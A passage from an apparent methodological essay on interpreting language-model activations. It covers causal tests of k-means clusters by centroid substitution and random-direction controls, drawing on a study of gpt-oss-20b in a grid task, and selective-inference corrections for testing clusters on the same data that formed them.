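These results are stronger evidence than any plot that the model uses the clusters, because they show that the later layers can respond to a centroid as they would to the token it represents. But they don't show that the cluster boundaries matter. The substitution overwrites the whole activation, so an ordinary activation from a single occurrence of "org" might have had the same effect. Each cluster also corresponds closely to one token, and the researcher didn't report this kind of test for broader groups such as "objects" and "spaces".

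Two examples also can't show how often the substitution works. Even if the researcher had chosen both at random, two successes in two attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. Examples chosen to illustrate a method provide even less information.

The experiment also needs a control with a random direction. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of the model's reasoning so far. This changed the model's choice to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction of the same length. Without the control, they might have mistaken the 3.6% for a small effect of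 the chosen direction.

Replacing all the activations in that window with those from another decision worked better, producing the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. A probe on the same activations predicted fairly well how settled the model's choice was (rank correlation 0.77). Information can thus be easy to decode from activations even when small edits to them barely affect the outcome. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model does not use this information, since other edits might have worked.

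A convincing test for Qwen would use hundreds of randomly chosen prompts and clusters, and compare each centroid with a random direction, an unrelated centroid and an ordinary activation from the same cluster. Swapping the centroids of two neighbouring "in" clusters would test the finer splits. If the "medical" centroid made medical continuations more likely than the "after a verb" centroid did, the model would be responding to more than the word "in" itself.

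Researchers can also consider the model's output when choosing k. *Cluster Paths* (2025) increases k until doing so no longer improves a measure of how faithfully the clusters track the network's decisions. This favours clusters that are relevant to the output, but clusters can track a decision without helping to cause it.

### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

The usual statistical test for whether two clusters differ in average activation is misleading, because k-means forms clusters by separating points that differ. Suppose k-means splits 100 points from a single one-dimensional Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in half. The halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, the difference between the means would have a standard error of 0.2. The observed difference of 1.6 is eight times that, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵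 even though there is only one group.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) explains why splitting the data doesn't solve this. A researcher could run k-means on half of the points, assign the other half to the resulting clusters and test only that other half. But the assignment still sorts the new points by position. In the example, new points to the left of the cut go into the left cluster, so its mean is again lower.

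Their correction is to calculate how often the centroids would be at least this far apart if the two clusters had the same true mean, counting only datasets for which k-means gives the same clusters at every step. To do this, they move the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centroids, leave everything else fixed, and find the distances at which k-means would still return the same result.

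For example, suppose k-means finds two clusters in one-dimensional data with centroids 3.1 apart, and would have returned the same clusters only if the centroids were at least 3 apart. If the difference between the means has a standard error of 0.8, the usual p-value is about 0.0001. This is the probability of a distance of at least 3.1 when the true means are equal. Under the same assumption, the probability of a distance of at least 3 is about 0.00018. The corrected p-value is the first probability divided by the second, or about 0.6, so a distance of 3.1 is unremarkable for clusters that k-means found.

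Chen and Witten compared the usual test with a corrected one on 1,500 MNIST images of the digit 0, which they divided into six clusters with k-means. The usual test gave extremely small p-values for every pair of clusters. Most of the corrected p-values were modest, and the exceptions were mostly pairs whose average images looked quite different. When they clustered a mixture of 0s, 1s, 3s and 8s with k = 4, the corrected p-values were small, so the corrected test can still detect real differences.

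The correction is harder to justify for hidden activations. It assumes that the points are independent and that their noise is Gaussian, with either equal variance in every dimension or known correlations that whitening can remove. Neighbouring speech frames are not independent, and massive activations in language models are far from Gaussian. A significant result also doesn't show that there is a gap between the groups. If points lie evenly along a line with very little noise around their true positions, the two halves of the line have different true means, and the corrected test should detect this difference.

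Even a valid test produces many false positives when it is applied to many pairs of clusters. The 500 clusters in the 2017 speech study form 124,750 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would give about 6,200 false positives if no clusters differed. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the correction so that one test can cover several clusters. For the tree-building methods that ConceptX and similar studies use, *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) provides an earlier version of the correction, which Chen and Witten built on.

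### Twelve clusters with numbers for names

A simpler way to avoid the problem is to compare clusters on something that k-means didn't use. Okcu and colleagues did this with the sentences that gpt-oss-20b wrote while reasoning about its next move. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence, reduced a sample of 25,000 sentences to 100 dimensions with PCA, and ran k-means with k = 12. They also tried HDBSCAN, but it labeled 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

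Okcu and colleagues then compared the clusters with labels for what each sentence does, such as reading the grid or working out a move. Normalised mutual information was only 0.131. If the 12 clusters were equally common, the four labels were equally common, and every cluster contained only one label, the score would have been about 0.72 rather than the maximum of 1. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the labels, which a language model assigned. In a sample they checked by hand, only 32% of the sentences labelled as checking earlier work actually did so.

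Because agreement was low, they referred to the clusters by number in their analysis. Naming each cluster after its majority label would have hidden how poorly most of the names fit.

The numbered clusters still carried some information about the model's decisions. Okcu and colleagues located the point in each piece of reasoning after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at that point, but only 5.9% of control sentences from similar positions in the same decisions. The control matters because some kinds of sentence become more common towards the end of any reasoning, whether or not the model has just settled on a move.

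Okcu and colleagues associate cluster 6 with changes of decision in general, not just with mistakes. Its sentences were 2.07 times as common as expected when the model switched from a good move to a worse one, and 1.77 times as common when it switched from a worse move to a good one. The researchers did not replace activations with the centroids of these clusters, so it remains open whether the model uses the groups when it decides.
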